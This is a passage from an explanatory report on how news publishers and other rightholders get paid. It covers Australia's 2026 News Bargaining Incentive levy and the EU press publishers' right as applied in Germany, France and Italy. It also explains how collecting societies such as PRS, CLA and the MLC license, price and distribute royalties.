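The platform can carry the unused part of its offset into later years in the fifth case but not in the last, because spending in a year with fewer than eight deals doesn't carry forward. Leaving out the eighth publisher would therefore cost the platform A$55 million, but no particular publisher gains much leverage from this, since the eighth deal can be with any registered news group.

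The fourth case is close to what large publishers wanted. Derek Wilding, a media law professor writing for UTS (2026) a week before the vote, expected that two or three big companies could each take a quarter of a platform's payments and leave the others to share the rest. Under the 17 per cent cap the government proposed in early August, the biggest useful deal in the example would have been A$6.1 million instead of A$9.2 million. AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) reported Nine and News Corp's objection that the lower cap undervalued the companies employing the most journalists. The government restored the old cap.

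Tax widens the cost gap between paying publishers and paying the charge. The ATO's guidance, *News bargaining incentive*, confirms that companies cannot deduct the charge from their taxable income. They can deduct payments to publishers. If the platform in the example pays Australia's 30 per cent company tax on its profits, A$36.7 million in deals costs it about A$25.7 million after tax, less than half of the A$55 million charge.

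The law counts spending as eligible if it supports the production of news or relates to news the platform makes available online. A platform that carries no news can therefore still sign deals that count. During the first years, temporary rules also let some advertising contracts count, up to 40 per cent of a deal's value. Some of the spending that offsets the charge may therefore be marketing that a platform would have bought anyway.

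### Who receives the charge

If platforms pay the levy instead of signing deals, the money goes into a new fund for news businesses. Julie Eisenberg, a researcher at the UTS Centre for Media Transition, described the formula after the law passed (UTS, 2026). Five per cent goes to Australian Associated Press, the newswire that supplies other outlets, and another 5 per cent to grants for publishers with revenue below A$150,000, which are too small to register under the 2021 code. Registered publishers share the other 90 per cent according to how many editorial staff they employ.

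Someone counts if they mainly find, check, report or edit public-interest news. Eligible freelancers count, but presenters and opinion writers do not. Each member of staff counts as 1.2 if the publisher is small or medium-sized, regional, or serves a diverse community. A publisher that takes the money must maintain its staff numbers over the following year and report on them. This requirement addresses one of the main complaints about the 2021 code.

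Publishers as a group would get more from the charge than from deals. In the example, the charge puts A$55 million into the fund, while deals would bring them between A$27.5 million and A$36.7 million. A large company might also do better from the fund. If it employed a quarter of the country's eligible staff, it would receive about A$12.4 million of the A$49.5 million left after the first 10 per cent, compared with A$9.2 million from the largest deal the platform has reason to sign in a year. But a publisher cannot simply choose the fund, because if it turns down a deal and the platform signs eight others, the charge disappears and so does the publisher's share.

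The law allows a publisher that already has a deal with Google to also claim its share of whatever Google or Meta pays into the fund. Several small publishers had asked the government to rule this out. Parliament also voted down amendments from independents and the Greens that would have enlarged the grants for small outlets and opened them to publishers with revenue up to A$20 million. Wilding thought that the deals mostly help large media companies and that smaller ones depend on money left in the fund. But Damian Morgan, president of Country Press Australia, told AdNews (*News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament*, 2026) that the best outcome would be deals, with no charge collected. His members, unlike most very small publishers, have signed deals before.

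### The publishers' complaint about revenue

Large publishers objected most to the government's decision on 3 August to change the tax from 2.25 per cent of all Australian revenue to 2.5 per cent of digital advertising revenue. Michael Miller, who runs News Corp in Australia, told AdNews (*News Bargaining Incentive tweaks spark backlash*, 2026) that the changes would "gut the incentive" for platforms to make fair deals. The assistant treasurer, Daniel Mulino, said the higher rate would leave the total about the same.

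Which of them was right depends on how much of a platform's revenue comes from advertising. At 2.5 per cent, the new base raises at least as much as the old one only if advertising makes up 90 per cent or more of the platform's Australian revenue. At the final rate of 2.75 per cent, that threshold falls to 82 per cent. Meta, which earns nearly everything from advertising, pays more under the final law than under the draft. Google, which also sells cloud services, phones and subscriptions, may pay less.

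Treasury estimated that the scheme would be worth A$200 million to A$250 million a year to the media. Henderson pointed out that the 2021 deals had reportedly been worth at least as much, so the new scheme might only replace them, five years later and with two more companies paying. The increase from 2.5 to 2.75 per cent would raise the estimate by a tenth, to between A$220 million and A$275 million, if everything else stayed the same. News Corp praised the law after it passed.

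### The platforms' objections and the American response

Meta's main argument, which it made in June, is that the tax has "no credible connection to news". It also repeated the platforms' old argument that publishers gain from the readers they are sent (AdNews, *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue*, 2026). CCIA likewise argued that the final law, which charges a platform even if it carries no news, is unrelated to news.

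The levy applies whether or not a platform carries news, because Meta could otherwise avoid it by dropping news in Australia, as it did in Canada. But this means the government can no longer argue that the platform is paying for something it uses. Mulino justified taxing only advertising by calling it "the part of the business which uses the news". That description fits Google's search pages better than Facebook, if Meta is right that its users see little news. The charge is easier to defend as a tax on a large industry to fund a public service, as some countries do for broadcasting.

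Companies and officials in the United States treat the charge as a tax on Americans. In April, the White House called the draft "foreign extortion" less than a day after the Australian government confirmed it, according to Capital Brief's *Trump's 'foreign extortion' blast opens new front in Canberra's big tech war*. Meta said in June that the charge breached the free trade agreement between the two countries and could bring an American response. The agreement forbids either country from offering a company an advantage on condition that it buys local content. CCIA argued in August that relief from the charge is such an advantage, because companies get it by paying Australian publishers. It also said that the law treats American companies worse than similar Australian ones.

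Gao (2026) points out in *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges* that the law names no country. But three of the four companies expected to pay are American, and none is Australian. Gao thinks the charge looks very much like a digital services tax, which some European countries levy on the local revenue of online companies and which President Trump has threatened to punish. Such taxes exist because, under the usual rules, which are about a century old, a company's profits are taxed mainly where it does its work, and a country has little claim to them just because the company's customers live there. An American platform can earn billions from Australian users while doing most of its work elsewhere.

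After the law passed, some Republicans called for retaliation against Australia, and CCIA urged the American government to prepare trade measures. In early September the White House warned Australia about separate draft rules on social media algorithms and compared their fines to digital services taxes (Stan, 2026, *White House warns Australia over social media algorithm rules carrying A$109M fines*). Eisenberg suspects that fear of such a response shaped the law from the start. Her centre had argued for a plain tax on platforms, with the proceeds shared among publishers and no deals involved. She thinks the government kept the link to the 2021 code partly because of trade concerns.

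At the end of August 2026 the platforms had yet to choose between signing deals and paying. The law covers reporting periods that began on or after 1 January 2025. Google and Meta report by calendar year, so their first period had ended eight months before parliament voted, and they can no longer reduce that year's bill with new deals. Eisenberg therefore expects the fund to hold significant money in its first year, since some platforms were signing few deals in 2025. Google and Meta must file their first returns by the end of December 2026 and pay within 21 days of the tax office's assessment. The government has told platforms to sign any deals before their reporting period ends, so Google and Meta have until 31 December to sign deals that count towards 2026.

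## Publishers' rights and regulator-set payments in Europe

Australia's new charge applies to large platforms whether or not they carry news. The European Union took a different approach in 2019, when Article 15 of its Copyright Directive gave newspapers, magazines and news sites their own right over online uses of their publications. A publisher can sell permission, give it for free or refuse it. But Article 15 does not require platforms to negotiate. When German publishers tried to charge Google under a similar earlier law, they ended up letting it use extracts from their publications for free.

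### What the right covers

Before 2019, a publisher suing over a copied article generally had to prove that it had acquired the copyright from the writer. Article 15 gives the publisher a separate right alongside the writer's. The text, reproduced in IPPT's *Article 15*, applies when an online service, such as a search engine, social network or press-monitoring firm, copies a publication or makes it available to the public. It does not cover links, "individual words or very short extracts", or private use by individuals.

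The publishers' right lasts two years, counted from the 1 January after publication, so an article from March 2024 keeps it until the end of 2026. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, says the right also excludes academic journals, blogs and anything first published before 6 June 2019. Most of a newspaper's archive is therefore not covered, although the ordinary copyright in each article continues. The right matters most for services that show or fetch recent news.

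Nobody has settled how long a "very short extract" can be. In 2015 an arbitration board in Germany suggested seven words, under the earlier German law. Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, treats an extract as very short if the reader would still need to consult the full article. Under either test, a search engine can show a link and a few words for free.

This makes the right quite different from a bargaining code. Under the Australian code, a designated platform could not refuse to negotiate, even if the publisher owned nothing that the platform used. Article 15 gives publishers a right they may refuse to license, but the platform may also decline to buy a license and show a bare link instead, so the right is worth only what the platform would lose by doing that.

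### German publishers and Google

In 2013 Germany created a similar right, lasting one year from publication. VG Media, a collecting society that represented Axel Springer and other publishers, published a tariff of up to 11 per cent of search engines' relevant revenue. In October 2014 Google responded that it would show only headlines and links for VG Media's publishers. Almost all of them granted Google free use before the change took effect. Axel Springer held out for four of its sites but soon granted free use for those too.

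The publishers also asked Germany's competition authority to intervene, but it declined in 2015, reasoning that even a dominant company did not have to take on the legal risk of showing extracts when the law was unclear. The patent office's arbitration board, which handles disputes over collecting societies' tariffs, then found VG Media's rate too high. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the publishers could not enforce the 2013 law because Germany had not notified the European Commission of it in advance.

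Germany adopted its version of Article 15 in 2021, and VG Media, by then renamed Corint Media, again sought payment from Google, asking for €420 million for 2022. Under an interim agreement reached through the arbitration board, Google pays it €3.2 million a year, less than 1 per cent of that amount, according to heise online's *ECJ ruling on ancillary copyright*. This payment does not show what the right is worth, because it is provisional and Corint Media does not represent every German publisher. The main dispute was still before the board in May 2026, almost five years after the new right took effect.

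### Competition orders in France

In September 2019, shortly before France's version of Article 15 took effect, Google announced that it would stop showing extracts and pictures from French publishers unless they allowed it for free. Most agreed. Unlike its German counterpart, the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, treated Google's conduct as a probable abuse of a dominant position. In its data on 32 press titles, search engines supplied between 26 and 90 per cent of the visits that came through other services, so these publishers could not realistically refuse.

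In April 2020 the authority ordered Google to negotiate in good faith, within three months, with any publisher or news agency that asked. Google could not change how it displayed their articles during the talks, which removed the threat that had worked in Germany.

The authority fined Google €500 million in July 2021 for disobeying its orders. Google had steered the talks towards News Showcase, the product it also used in Australia, instead of negotiating a price for its existing use of the articles. It had also tried to leave out news agencies and had given publishers too little information to judge its offers. In 2022 Google made binding five-year commitments to disclose the relevant data, make an offer within three months of a request, accept arbitration if talks failed, and let an independent trustee monitor its conduct.

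In March 2024 the authority fined Google another €250 million for breaking several of these commitments. One breach involved Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini. Google had used content from publishers and news agencies to train the model behind it without telling them or the authority. Until late September 2023 it also gave publishers no way to keep their content out of Bard without affecting how it appeared in other Google services, including search. Google did not dispute the facts.

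This fine was for concealing the use from publishers who were negotiating with Google, and the authority left open whether training a model falls under the press publishers' right. Both fines went to the French state. Publishers gained through licensing deals, such as those with the news agency AFP and with *Le Monde*, which The Next Web's *Meta loses Italian publisher pay case at EU’s top court* attributes to the French approach. Because the French method depends on competition law, it works only against a company that dominates its market, and only after an investigation.

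### How Italy's regulator sets a price

Italian copyright law includes a duty to negotiate and has the regulator, AGCOM, set the payment when talks fail. Under AGCOM's *Regolamento in materia di individuazione dei criteri di riferimento* (2023), either the publisher or the platform can apply to AGCOM if they have not agreed within 30 days of the first request to negotiate. Each side submits a figure. AGCOM decides which one meets its criteria, and if neither does, it sets the amount itself.

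That last power makes the procedure gentler than the Australian one, in which the panel almost always has to choose one of the two offers. An exaggerated claim is less risky for a publisher in Italy, because AGCOM can reject it without accepting the platform's figure. However, AGCOM publishes its method in detail, so a publisher with the right data could work out the result in advance.

AGCOM takes the advertising revenue that the platform earns from the publisher's articles and subtracts the advertising revenue that the publisher earns from visitors the platform sends it. The publisher receives up to 70 per cent of the difference. If a platform earns €1 million from a publisher's articles and sends it visitors worth €400,000 in advertising, the publisher can receive at most €420,000. A publisher that earns more from the visitors than the platform earns from the articles would receive nothing.

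The formula leaves out benefits that are hard to measure, such as the subscriptions publishers sell to visitors from the platform and the value to the platform of the data it collects on people who read news. AGCOM's *Nota metodologica per la determinazione dell’equo compenso ex art. 43-bis LDA* explains that the regulator chose the 70 per cent ceiling by looking at comparable agreements and then balancing the interests involved, including press freedom and the publishers' weaker position. The ceiling is a judgement, and AGCOM gives no calculation for it.

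Seven criteria determine the percentage. The table shows the maximum each can contribute, what AGCOM gave the publisher GEDI in its case against Meta, and what AGCOM's scale would give a hypothetical local news site. The hypothetical site was founded after 2000, employs five journalists, invests a little more each year and accounts for 0.3 per cent of the use of Italian news on the platform.

| Criterion | Maximum effect, in percentage points | GEDI | Small local site |
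|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the publisher's articles on the platform | +20 | 20 | 16 |
| The publisher's online audience | +17 | 17 | 13 |
| Number of journalists | +14 | 14 | 10 |
| Growth in the publisher's investment in technology | +10 | 5 | 5 |
| Growth in the platform's investment in carrying news | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| Codes of conduct that each side has signed | +6 | 3 | 3 |
| Age of the publisher's oldest title | +3 | 3 | 1 |
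| Total | 70 | 62 | 48 |

GEDI owns *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*. It earned full marks for age partly through the *Gazzetta di Mantova*, founded in 1664, which it had since sold. The invented site has a tiny fraction of GEDI's readers and staff, but its percentage is only 14 points lower. AGCOM designed the scale to avoid penalising publishers for their size. The payment still depends mainly on use, because the percentage applies to revenue that rises and falls with the attention the articles get.

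### The GEDI decisions

AGCOM's first decision on a platform, *Delibera n. 278/24/CONS* (2024), concerned Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The regulator rejected both sides' offers and made its own estimate. It worked out the part of Bing's advertising revenue attributable to Italian publishers from how often their pages appeared in the results, and assigned GEDI a share of that in proportion to its clicks. It then subtracted GEDI's earnings from visitors that Bing had sent and applied a rate of 63 per cent to the remainder.

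AGCOM blacked out the sums in the published text, but 9colonne's *Microsoft ordered to compensate Repubblica publisher* gives them as €335,330 for 2021 and €393,510 for 2022. At 63 per cent, the 2022 payment implies that Bing earned only about €625,000 more from GEDI's articles that year than GEDI earned from Bing's visitors. This is a small amount for one of Italy's largest news groups, but few Italians search with Bing, and the same method could produce far more if applied to Google. Italian law requires publishers to pass between 2 and 5 per cent of the compensation to the writers, which gives GEDI's journalists between about €15,000 and €36,000 to share for the two years.

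The Facebook decision was harder to make, because Facebook sells advertising according to who is looking and not according to what appears next to it. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 180/25/CONS* (2025) therefore works from the time people spend reading news. The method is easier to follow with invented figures:

1. Suppose Italians spend an average of ten hours a month on Facebook and one hour a month reading news online, and 40 per cent of online news readers use Facebook for it. AGCOM multiplies the one hour by 40 per cent and divides by ten, which makes news 4 per cent of the time on Facebook.
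2. If Facebook earns €500 million from advertising in Italy, news accounts for €20 million.
3. AGCOM keeps only the part that it attributes to publishers' posts. If that is half, €10 million remains.
4. If GEDI publishes a tenth of those posts, its articles bring in €1 million.
5. If GEDI earns €200,000 from visitors that Facebook sends, the difference is €800,000, and 62 per cent of it is €496,000.

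AGCOM called its estimate prudent because advertising revenue depends on more than time. But the first step assumes that people who use Facebook for news do all their online news reading there, which probably makes the share too high. The third step is more contentious because it relies on articles that publishers post to Facebook themselves, although AGCOM's own rules exclude articles that publishers upload to a platform. The regulator reasoned that Meta is reusing a publisher's post once Facebook's software places it in other people's feeds.

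AGCOM had to rely on such estimates partly because it could not get the data it wanted. A platform must give the publisher or AGCOM the information needed for the calculation within 30 days of a request, or the regulator can fine it up to 1 per cent of its Italian turnover. In April 2024 AGCOM asked Meta for its advertising revenue in Italy, the share of posts that came from publishers and from users, and the attention that GEDI and its main rivals received. Meta challenged the request in court, and the judges suspended and then annulled it. AGCOM sent a narrower request, which Meta also challenged. The regulator then turned to audience-measurement firms such as Comscore.

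The regulation gives AGCOM 60 working days to decide, not counting suspensions. GEDI applied in September 2023 and received its decision against Meta 22 months later, in July 2025. AGCOM decided a third case, on LinkedIn, in December 2025 (*Delibera n. 321/25/CONS*).

Even then, AGCOM's figure does not bind the parties. Di Giorgi (2026), who works for AGCOM, describes it in *Meta v. AGCOM* as a technical benchmark for the negotiations. If the parties still don't sign a contract, either can go to a civil court. A publisher that wins at AGCOM therefore gains an official estimate for its next talks. GEDI's chief executive said after the Microsoft decision that he would use it to open negotiations with other platforms.

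The Italian rules also forbid platforms from reducing a publisher's visibility in search results during negotiations. This bars Google from doing in Italy, during that period, what it did in Germany in 2014. The rule does not mention social media feeds.

### The Court of Justice's conditions

Meta had asked an administrative court in Rome to annul the whole regulation, and that court referred the question of whether the Italian system was compatible with EU law to the Court of Justice. The judgment came on 12 May 2026 and was the Court's first interpretation of Article 15. The press release, Court of Justice of the European Union's *Member States may make provision for publishers of press publications* (2026), sets out three conditions for a right to fair payment:

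- the payment must be in return for the publisher's permission to use its publications;
- the publisher must remain free to refuse permission or to give it for nothing;
- a platform that does not use the publications must not have to pay.

The judgment also requires the duties and penalties to be proportionate (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case C‑797/23 / Judgment*, 2026). Within those limits, the Court accepted the duties to negotiate and hand over data, the rule on visibility, and AGCOM's powers to establish criteria, set an amount and impose fines. It agreed that these restrict a platform's freedom to conduct a business, but considered the restriction justified by the need for a fair market in copyright and a diverse press.

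Its reasons closely match the economics of the negotiation. Only the platforms know what they earn from news, so publishers bargain from a weaker position. A platform that demotes a publisher's articles during talks can put pressure on the publisher and also hide what the articles are worth, since fewer people will see them.

Di Giorgi reads the judgment as an endorsement of the Italian model. The copyright scholar Rosati (2026) is more cautious in *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law*, and thinks early reports of a victory over large technology companies were probably wrong. The Italian court must still decide whether the law, as written, meets the conditions. Rosati also expects litigation over whether a social network "uses" an article when one of its members posts it. AGCOM's award against Meta depends on the answer, because it counts only revenue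 from posts that publishers uploaded themselves. If the courts decide that Meta does not use those posts, there will be no revenue on which to base the award.

Meta could also stop carrying news in Italy, as it did in Canada, and under the judgment it would then owe nothing. A member state could not prevent this by copying Australia's levy as a way of applying Article 15, because the levy applies whether or not a platform uses news. The state would need another legal basis, most obviously its power to tax. Italy already has a digital services tax of 3 per cent on large online companies. Giving the proceeds of such a tax to publishers would be a subsidy, so the government would have to comply with EU state aid rules.

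The Court held that a member state cannot replace the publisher's right to prohibit with "a mere right to compensation". Rosati infers that proposals to let AI developers train on protected works without consent, in exchange for payment, have no legal foundation. Her conclusion holds for a national government that tries to rewrite Article 15 on its own. It is less clear for the EU legislature, which can amend the directive and has long allowed private copying on condition that rightholders receive compensation. The judgment also does not settle whether a chatbot that summarises a news article uses it in the sense of Article 15, which is an issue in a separate case, *Like Company v Google*.

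## How collecting societies license, price and pay out

Corint Media, which bargains with Google for German publishers, is one of many collecting societies. Composers have formed them since the nineteenth century, and music still brings in most of the money. The societies in CISAC, their international confederation, collected €13.97 billion in 2024, according to the *CISAC Global Collections Report 2025* from GEMA, the German music society (2025). The total for 2025 was about 11 per cent higher, partly because of a one-off effect from American streaming royalties (Schlinger, 2026, *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*).

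### From a concert to a songwriter's account

PRS for Music represents more than 190,000 songwriters, composers and music publishers in the United Kingdom. A songwriter who joins transfers to PRS the right to perform her songs in public, which lets PRS license them without asking her each time. PRS also has agreements with foreign societies, so one licence from PRS covers most of the world's published music.

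Suppose a band plays in a hall where 400 people have paid £25 each. Under the tariff, or price list, that the UK's Copyright Tribunal approved for concerts in 2018, the promoter owes 4.2 per cent of ticket sales, or £420. The fee is the same whichever songs the band plays, which makes this a blanket licence. PRS needs a list of the songs to find out whom to pay. It received more than 231,000 such setlists in 2025, according to CISAC's *PRS for Music expands the reach of royalties across the industry* (2026).

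PRS deducts its costs before it pays anyone. In 2025 it kept about 17 per cent of its public performance income, going by the figures in PRS for Music's *Annual Transparency Report* (2026). At that rate, £348 of the £420 is left. If the band played 20 songs of equal length, each song earns £17.40. For a song by two writers whose publisher takes the usual half, the publisher gets £8.70 and each writer £4.35.

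Streaming costs much less to administer, because a service can send PRS an electronic record of every track it played. PRS kept 7.5 per cent of its online income and now pays out the rest monthly. It kept 5 per cent of the money that foreign societies sent, but those societies had already deducted their own costs. In total, PRS collected £1.25 billion in 2025 and paid out £1.07 billion, on average about four months after receiving the money.

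### Copying in schools and offices

In Britain, payments for copying text pass through two collecting societies before they reach the owners. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells schools, universities, public bodies and companies a licence to copy from more than 8 million publications. Its business licences now also let staff put that material into AI prompts. CLA is owned by four other societies, which pay the owners: ALCS for writers, PLS for publishers, and DACS and PICSEL for artists and picture owners. CLA's *Annual Transparency Report* (2025) reports revenue of £108.9 million and payments of £95.4 million for the year to March 2025.

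CLA deducts 11 per cent from the fee for a renewed licence and 40 per cent from the fee for a new one. If a university renews for £1,000, CLA keeps £110 and passes on £890. If the £890 is divided in the same proportions as the four societies' receipts that year, PLS receives £500, ALCS £323 and the two visual arts societies £67. ALCS then deducts a 10 per cent commission, which leaves £291 for writers. It later refunded part of the commission, reducing the rate to 6 per cent (ALCS, *Annual Transparency Report*, 2025).

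ALCS makes two main payments a year. In March 2025 it paid more than £35 million to over 111,000 writers, an average of roughly £315 each (ALCS, *Review of the Year 2024–2025*, 2025).

### Payment by record and payment by sample

Nobody records every page that a teacher photocopies, so text-copying societies rely heavily on surveys, which can go out of date. The Copyright Agency (2026) is still basing its 2026 payment for copying in Australian schools on survey data from 2019 to March 2020, supplemented by titles that teachers listed in later questionnaires. The schools and the agency agreed in 2017 to develop a method that would take less of teachers' time. They could not agree on one, and the agency applied to Australia's Copyright Tribunal in May 2021. The two sides are still working on a method with the tribunal.

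Sampling plays reduces processing costs and raises the payment for each sampled play. Suppose a society has £10,000 to divide for 1,000 plays of 13 songs, and processing the record of one play costs £1. If it processes all 1,000, it spends £1,000 and pays £9 a play. If it processes 20 plays chosen at random, it spends £20 and has £9,980 left, so it pays £499 for each sampled play.

| Song | Plays | Payment from full records | Payment from one likely sample | Average over many samples |
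|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | £5,400 | £5,988 (12 plays sampled) | £5,988 |
| B | 300 | £2,700 | £2,994 (6 plays sampled) | £2,994 |
| C | 90 | £810 | £998 (2 plays sampled) | £898 |
| Ten other songs | 1 each | £9 each | Nothing | £10 each |
| Total | 1,000 | £9,000 | £9,980 | £9,980 |

On average, every song earns more from the sample, because less of the money goes on administration. But each of the ten least-played songs has only a 2 per cent chance of appearing in the sample, in which case it earns £499 for a single play. A writer whose only song is one of these ten will probably earn nothing. Song C has a 15 per cent chance of earning nothing. The sample is accurate for popular songs, but what the rest earn depends largely on chance.

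However, full records are not always better. If processing each play cost £10, the society would spend the whole £10,000 on working out whom to pay. As processing has become cheaper, music societies have moved towards full records, especially for streaming. They still use samples, or substitutes such as radio playlists, for music played in shops and bars.

### Why one licence gives the seller power

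A blanket licence reduces the number of agreements needed. If 100 radio stations each had to deal with 10,000 songwriters, they would need a million agreements. Through a collecting society, they need only 10,100. If each agreement costs $20 to make, the saving is almost $20 million. The station also doesn't have to know in advance what it will play, and since an extra song adds nothing to the fee, it has no reason to play less music than its listeners want.

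Collective licensing also removes competition between songwriters. A station needs music from some songwriters but can easily do without any one of them. A society that could withhold its whole repertoire could therefore charge the station nearly everything that music is worth to it.

Having several collecting societies does not solve the problem of their market power. In the United States, ASCAP and BMI represent different writers, and many songs have co-writers in both, so most stations need both licences. When a buyer needs two products together, two separate sellers may charge more in total than one seller would, because each sets its price without considering how many customers the other will lose as a result. Governments have therefore mostly accepted powerful societies and regulated what they can charge.

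### Rate courts, tribunals and the EU directive

In 1941 the US Justice Department brought competition cases against ASCAP and BMI. Both settled by consent decree, a court-approved agreement that binds the defendant. The decrees are still in force, with amendments. ASCAP must license anyone who applies and offer similar users similar terms, and its members can still license their songs directly. An applicant can start playing the music before agreeing a price. If talks fail, a federal judge in New York, known in this role as the rate court, sets a reasonable fee.

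Because ASCAP cannot withhold its music, if negotiations fail it can expect only what a judge is likely to award. That rate depends heavily on which comparisons the judge uses. For its licence to Pandora, an internet radio service, ASCAP asked the court for 1.85 per cent of revenue in 2011, rising to 3 per cent by 2015. In 2014 the judge set the rate at 1.85 per cent for all five years, giving little weight to the higher rates that large publishers had negotiated directly with Pandora. A year later another judge relied on those direct deals and awarded BMI 2.5 per cent of Pandora's revenue.

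American streaming services pay for copying songs, as distinct from performing them, under a statutory licence. The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three federal judges, sets the rates every five years. In October 2026 Spotify, Apple, Amazon, Pandora and Google filed their proposals for 2028 to 2032 (Music Business Worldwide, *Here's exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want to*, 2026). These cases can continue long after the music has been played. Services paid the old rates for 2021 and 2022 while the new ones were in dispute, and the collective that handles the money began processing the difference only in September 2024.

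In the United Kingdom, users and their trade associations can ask the Copyright Tribunal to decide whether a tariff is reasonable. The tribunal compares the tariff with the terms of similar licences and can change it. The tribunal helps most when users are organised well enough to bring a case. The Music Venue Trust, which represents small venues, has called for more transparency about licensing fees, while other organisations have defended PRS for Music (Music Week, *PRS For Music royalty collections increase 8% to £1.2 billion in 2025*).

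The European Union's 2014 directive on collective management requires tariffs to be reasonable in relation to the economic value of the use. Members may choose which society to join, withdraw their rights on notice and vote on how the society distributes its money. A society must normally pay out within nine months of the end of the financial year in which it collected the money, and must publish an annual transparency report. The United Kingdom kept these rules after leaving the EU, which is why the PRS, CLA and ALCS figures are public. By contrast, nobody outside the parties could check the payments under Australia's bargaining code.

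### Why joint bargaining needs permission

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty normally prohibit competitors from agreeing on a price, even if each competitor is small and the buyer is very large. Songwriters who set one price through a collecting society come close to doing this.

In 1979 the US Supreme Court considered the broadcaster CBS's argument that blanket licences were illegal price-fixing. The Court refused to ban them outright, reasoning that immediate access to millions of songs was a different product from a licence for one song, and that no individual composer could supply it. Courts therefore have to weigh the benefits of a blanket licence against its effect on competition. The lower court then ruled for the societies, partly because CBS could have gone to the composers directly.

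This defence is weaker for a group that only negotiates. A newspaper might get only $1.5 million for its archive from a developer that already has a close rival's archive. If the two publishers bargain together, their archives are worth $10 million to the developer, and licensing them loses the publishers $2 million in subscriptions, then the gain is $8 million. An even split gives the publishers $6 million, enough to cover their loss and half the gain, or $3 million each. The developer gets the same archives at a higher price. Small publishers may well need the money to survive, but this is not normally a defence under competition law.

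Permission to bargain collectively can come from a statute or from a competition authority that finds the public benefit greater than the harm. Australia's code let publishers bargain with a platform as a group, and in 2021 the ACCC separately authorised the members of Country Press Australia to negotiate together with Google and Facebook. An authority can attach conditions, such as requiring that every member stay free to make its own deal, so that the buyer has an alternative to dealing with the group.

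### Levies for copying that nobody can observe

A collecting society can bill a concert hall but cannot know what people copy at home, so since the 1960s many countries have allowed private copying and put a charge on the equipment. Manufacturers and importers of phones, tablets and blank storage usually pay a set amount per device, which they can pass on in the price. CISAC's *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026) counts 51 countries with such systems, 31 of them in Europe. The systems raised €1.06 billion in 2024, according to OPI's *New Private Copying Global Study highlights the continued importance of private copying*. CISAC estimates that they cost consumers between €1.14 a year for someone with few devices and €3.19 for a member of a household with many.

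In France, a commission sets the charge for each type of device from its storage capacity and from surveys of what people copy. Rightholders hold half the seats, and manufacturers and consumers a quarter each. A single body, Copie France, bills the importers and passes the money to the societies. The law fixes how different groups share it:

- for music, authors get half, and performers and producers a quarter each;
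- for film and television, the three groups get a third each;
- for text and pictures, authors and publishers get half each.

Each society then divides its share among its members, mostly in proportion to how much people use their works.

The societies must spend a quarter of the levy on new works, live performance, training for artists and arts education. *Rapport du Gouvernement au Parlement sur la rémunération pour copie privée* (Alaoui, Maréchal and colleagues, 2022), a review for the French government, put this share at about €75 million a year. The total levy has since fallen from about €300 million to around €250 million a year, according to minutes published by the Ministère de la Culture (2025). More than 20 countries have laws that reserve part of their levies for social or cultural purposes.

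The accounts of the CFC (2025), which distributes the French press publishers' share, show how large these deductions are. Of the €2.82 million it received, €706,000 (a quarter) went to cultural projects, €64,000 to its own costs and €51,000 into a reserve. It added back €41,000 from an old reserve, which left €2.04 million for publishers. It divided this among five kinds of press, from regional newspapers to trade magazines, using a survey of copying habits. Each kind received between 16 and 25 per cent.

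Alaoui and colleagues found serious faults in how France sets the charge. The surveys had too few participants and too many questions, and some of the assumptions dated from 2012. The calculated charges were so high that the commission then negotiated large reductions that were not based on the calculation. The final tariff is therefore largely the result of bargaining between those who receive the money and those who pay it. Businesses should not have to pay the charge on devices they use only for work, but exemptions and refunds covered only about 7 per cent of the phones sold to businesses in 2021.

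The levy's defenders reply that it pays creators without anyone monitoring what people do on their own devices. That is a strong argument where the alternative is to pay creators nothing. CISAC also denies that the burden on consumers keeps growing, since revenue after inflation is about the same as in 2007 to 2010. But steady revenue can also be read as a weakness, because people now stream much of what they once copied, and the levy is harder to justify as copying declines.

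### Small payments and administrative costs

Payments from a pool are very unequal. Half of the nearly 200,000 French authors and performers who shared in the levy in 2020 received less than €80, while the average was €600 because a few people received large payments. The 4,541 writers PRS paid for the first time in 2025 received about £430 each on average. Even well-known authors can get little from copying. Joanne Harris, who wrote *Chocolat*, received between £100 and £1,000 from ALCS in 2024–25.

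Societies answer that they pay according to use, and that listeners and readers concentrate on a few works. The SAA, which represents European societies for screenwriters and directors, adds in *CMOs challenges in the AI era* (2025) that societies are used to handling mass uses and can get money to smaller authors. Its point is fair, because a writer owed £50 could never collect it from thousands of schools herself. But £50 will rarely affect whether she writes another book. France's cultural grants probably do more for new work than the smallest payments do, although the authors whose works people copied give up a quarter of the levy to fund them.

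PRS gives its costs as 10.4 per cent of income in its transparency report and 8 per cent in its PRS for Music annual accounts, which leave out donations and subsidies. GEMA reports 14.1 per cent, and SGAE, the Spanish society, charges 16.57 per cent (CISAC, *SGAE distributed 360 million euros among over 97,000 members in 2025*). Societies count costs differently and have different mixes of customers, so these ratios are only a rough guide to efficiency. Licensing thousands of pubs costs more than licensing Spotify, so a society could lower its ratio by ignoring the pubs, but the writers whose songs are played there would then receive less. Some costs are harder to defend, as when PRS kept its deductions from broadcasting and public performance higher for another year to cover a deficit left by past errors in its own distributions.

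### Money without an owner

Since 2021 the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) has administered the American statutory licence for streaming. Each service sends it the fees and a list of the recordings people played. The MLC then works out which song each recording contains and who owns it, which is difficult when a song has several writers or nobody has registered it. According to The MLC's *2025 Annual Royalty Recap*, its match rate in 2025 averaged 85 per cent at the first attempt and 90 per cent after it tried again with new registrations.

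In February 2026 it was holding $614.9 million. It could not match $328.2 million of this to any registered song. For another $260.5 million it knew the song, but nobody had claimed some of the ownership shares. The remaining $26.2 million was on hold because of disputes and legal questions.

The law requires the MLC to hold unclaimed royalties for at least three years while it keeps looking for the owners. It must then divide what is left among the owners it has already identified, in proportion to their earnings. The MLC's *Market Share Distributions* gives April 2027 as the start date for these payments, beginning with the money from January 2021. If one publisher's songs earned a fifth of the matched royalties from a service in a given month, the publisher will also get about a fifth of that service's unclaimed royalties for the month.

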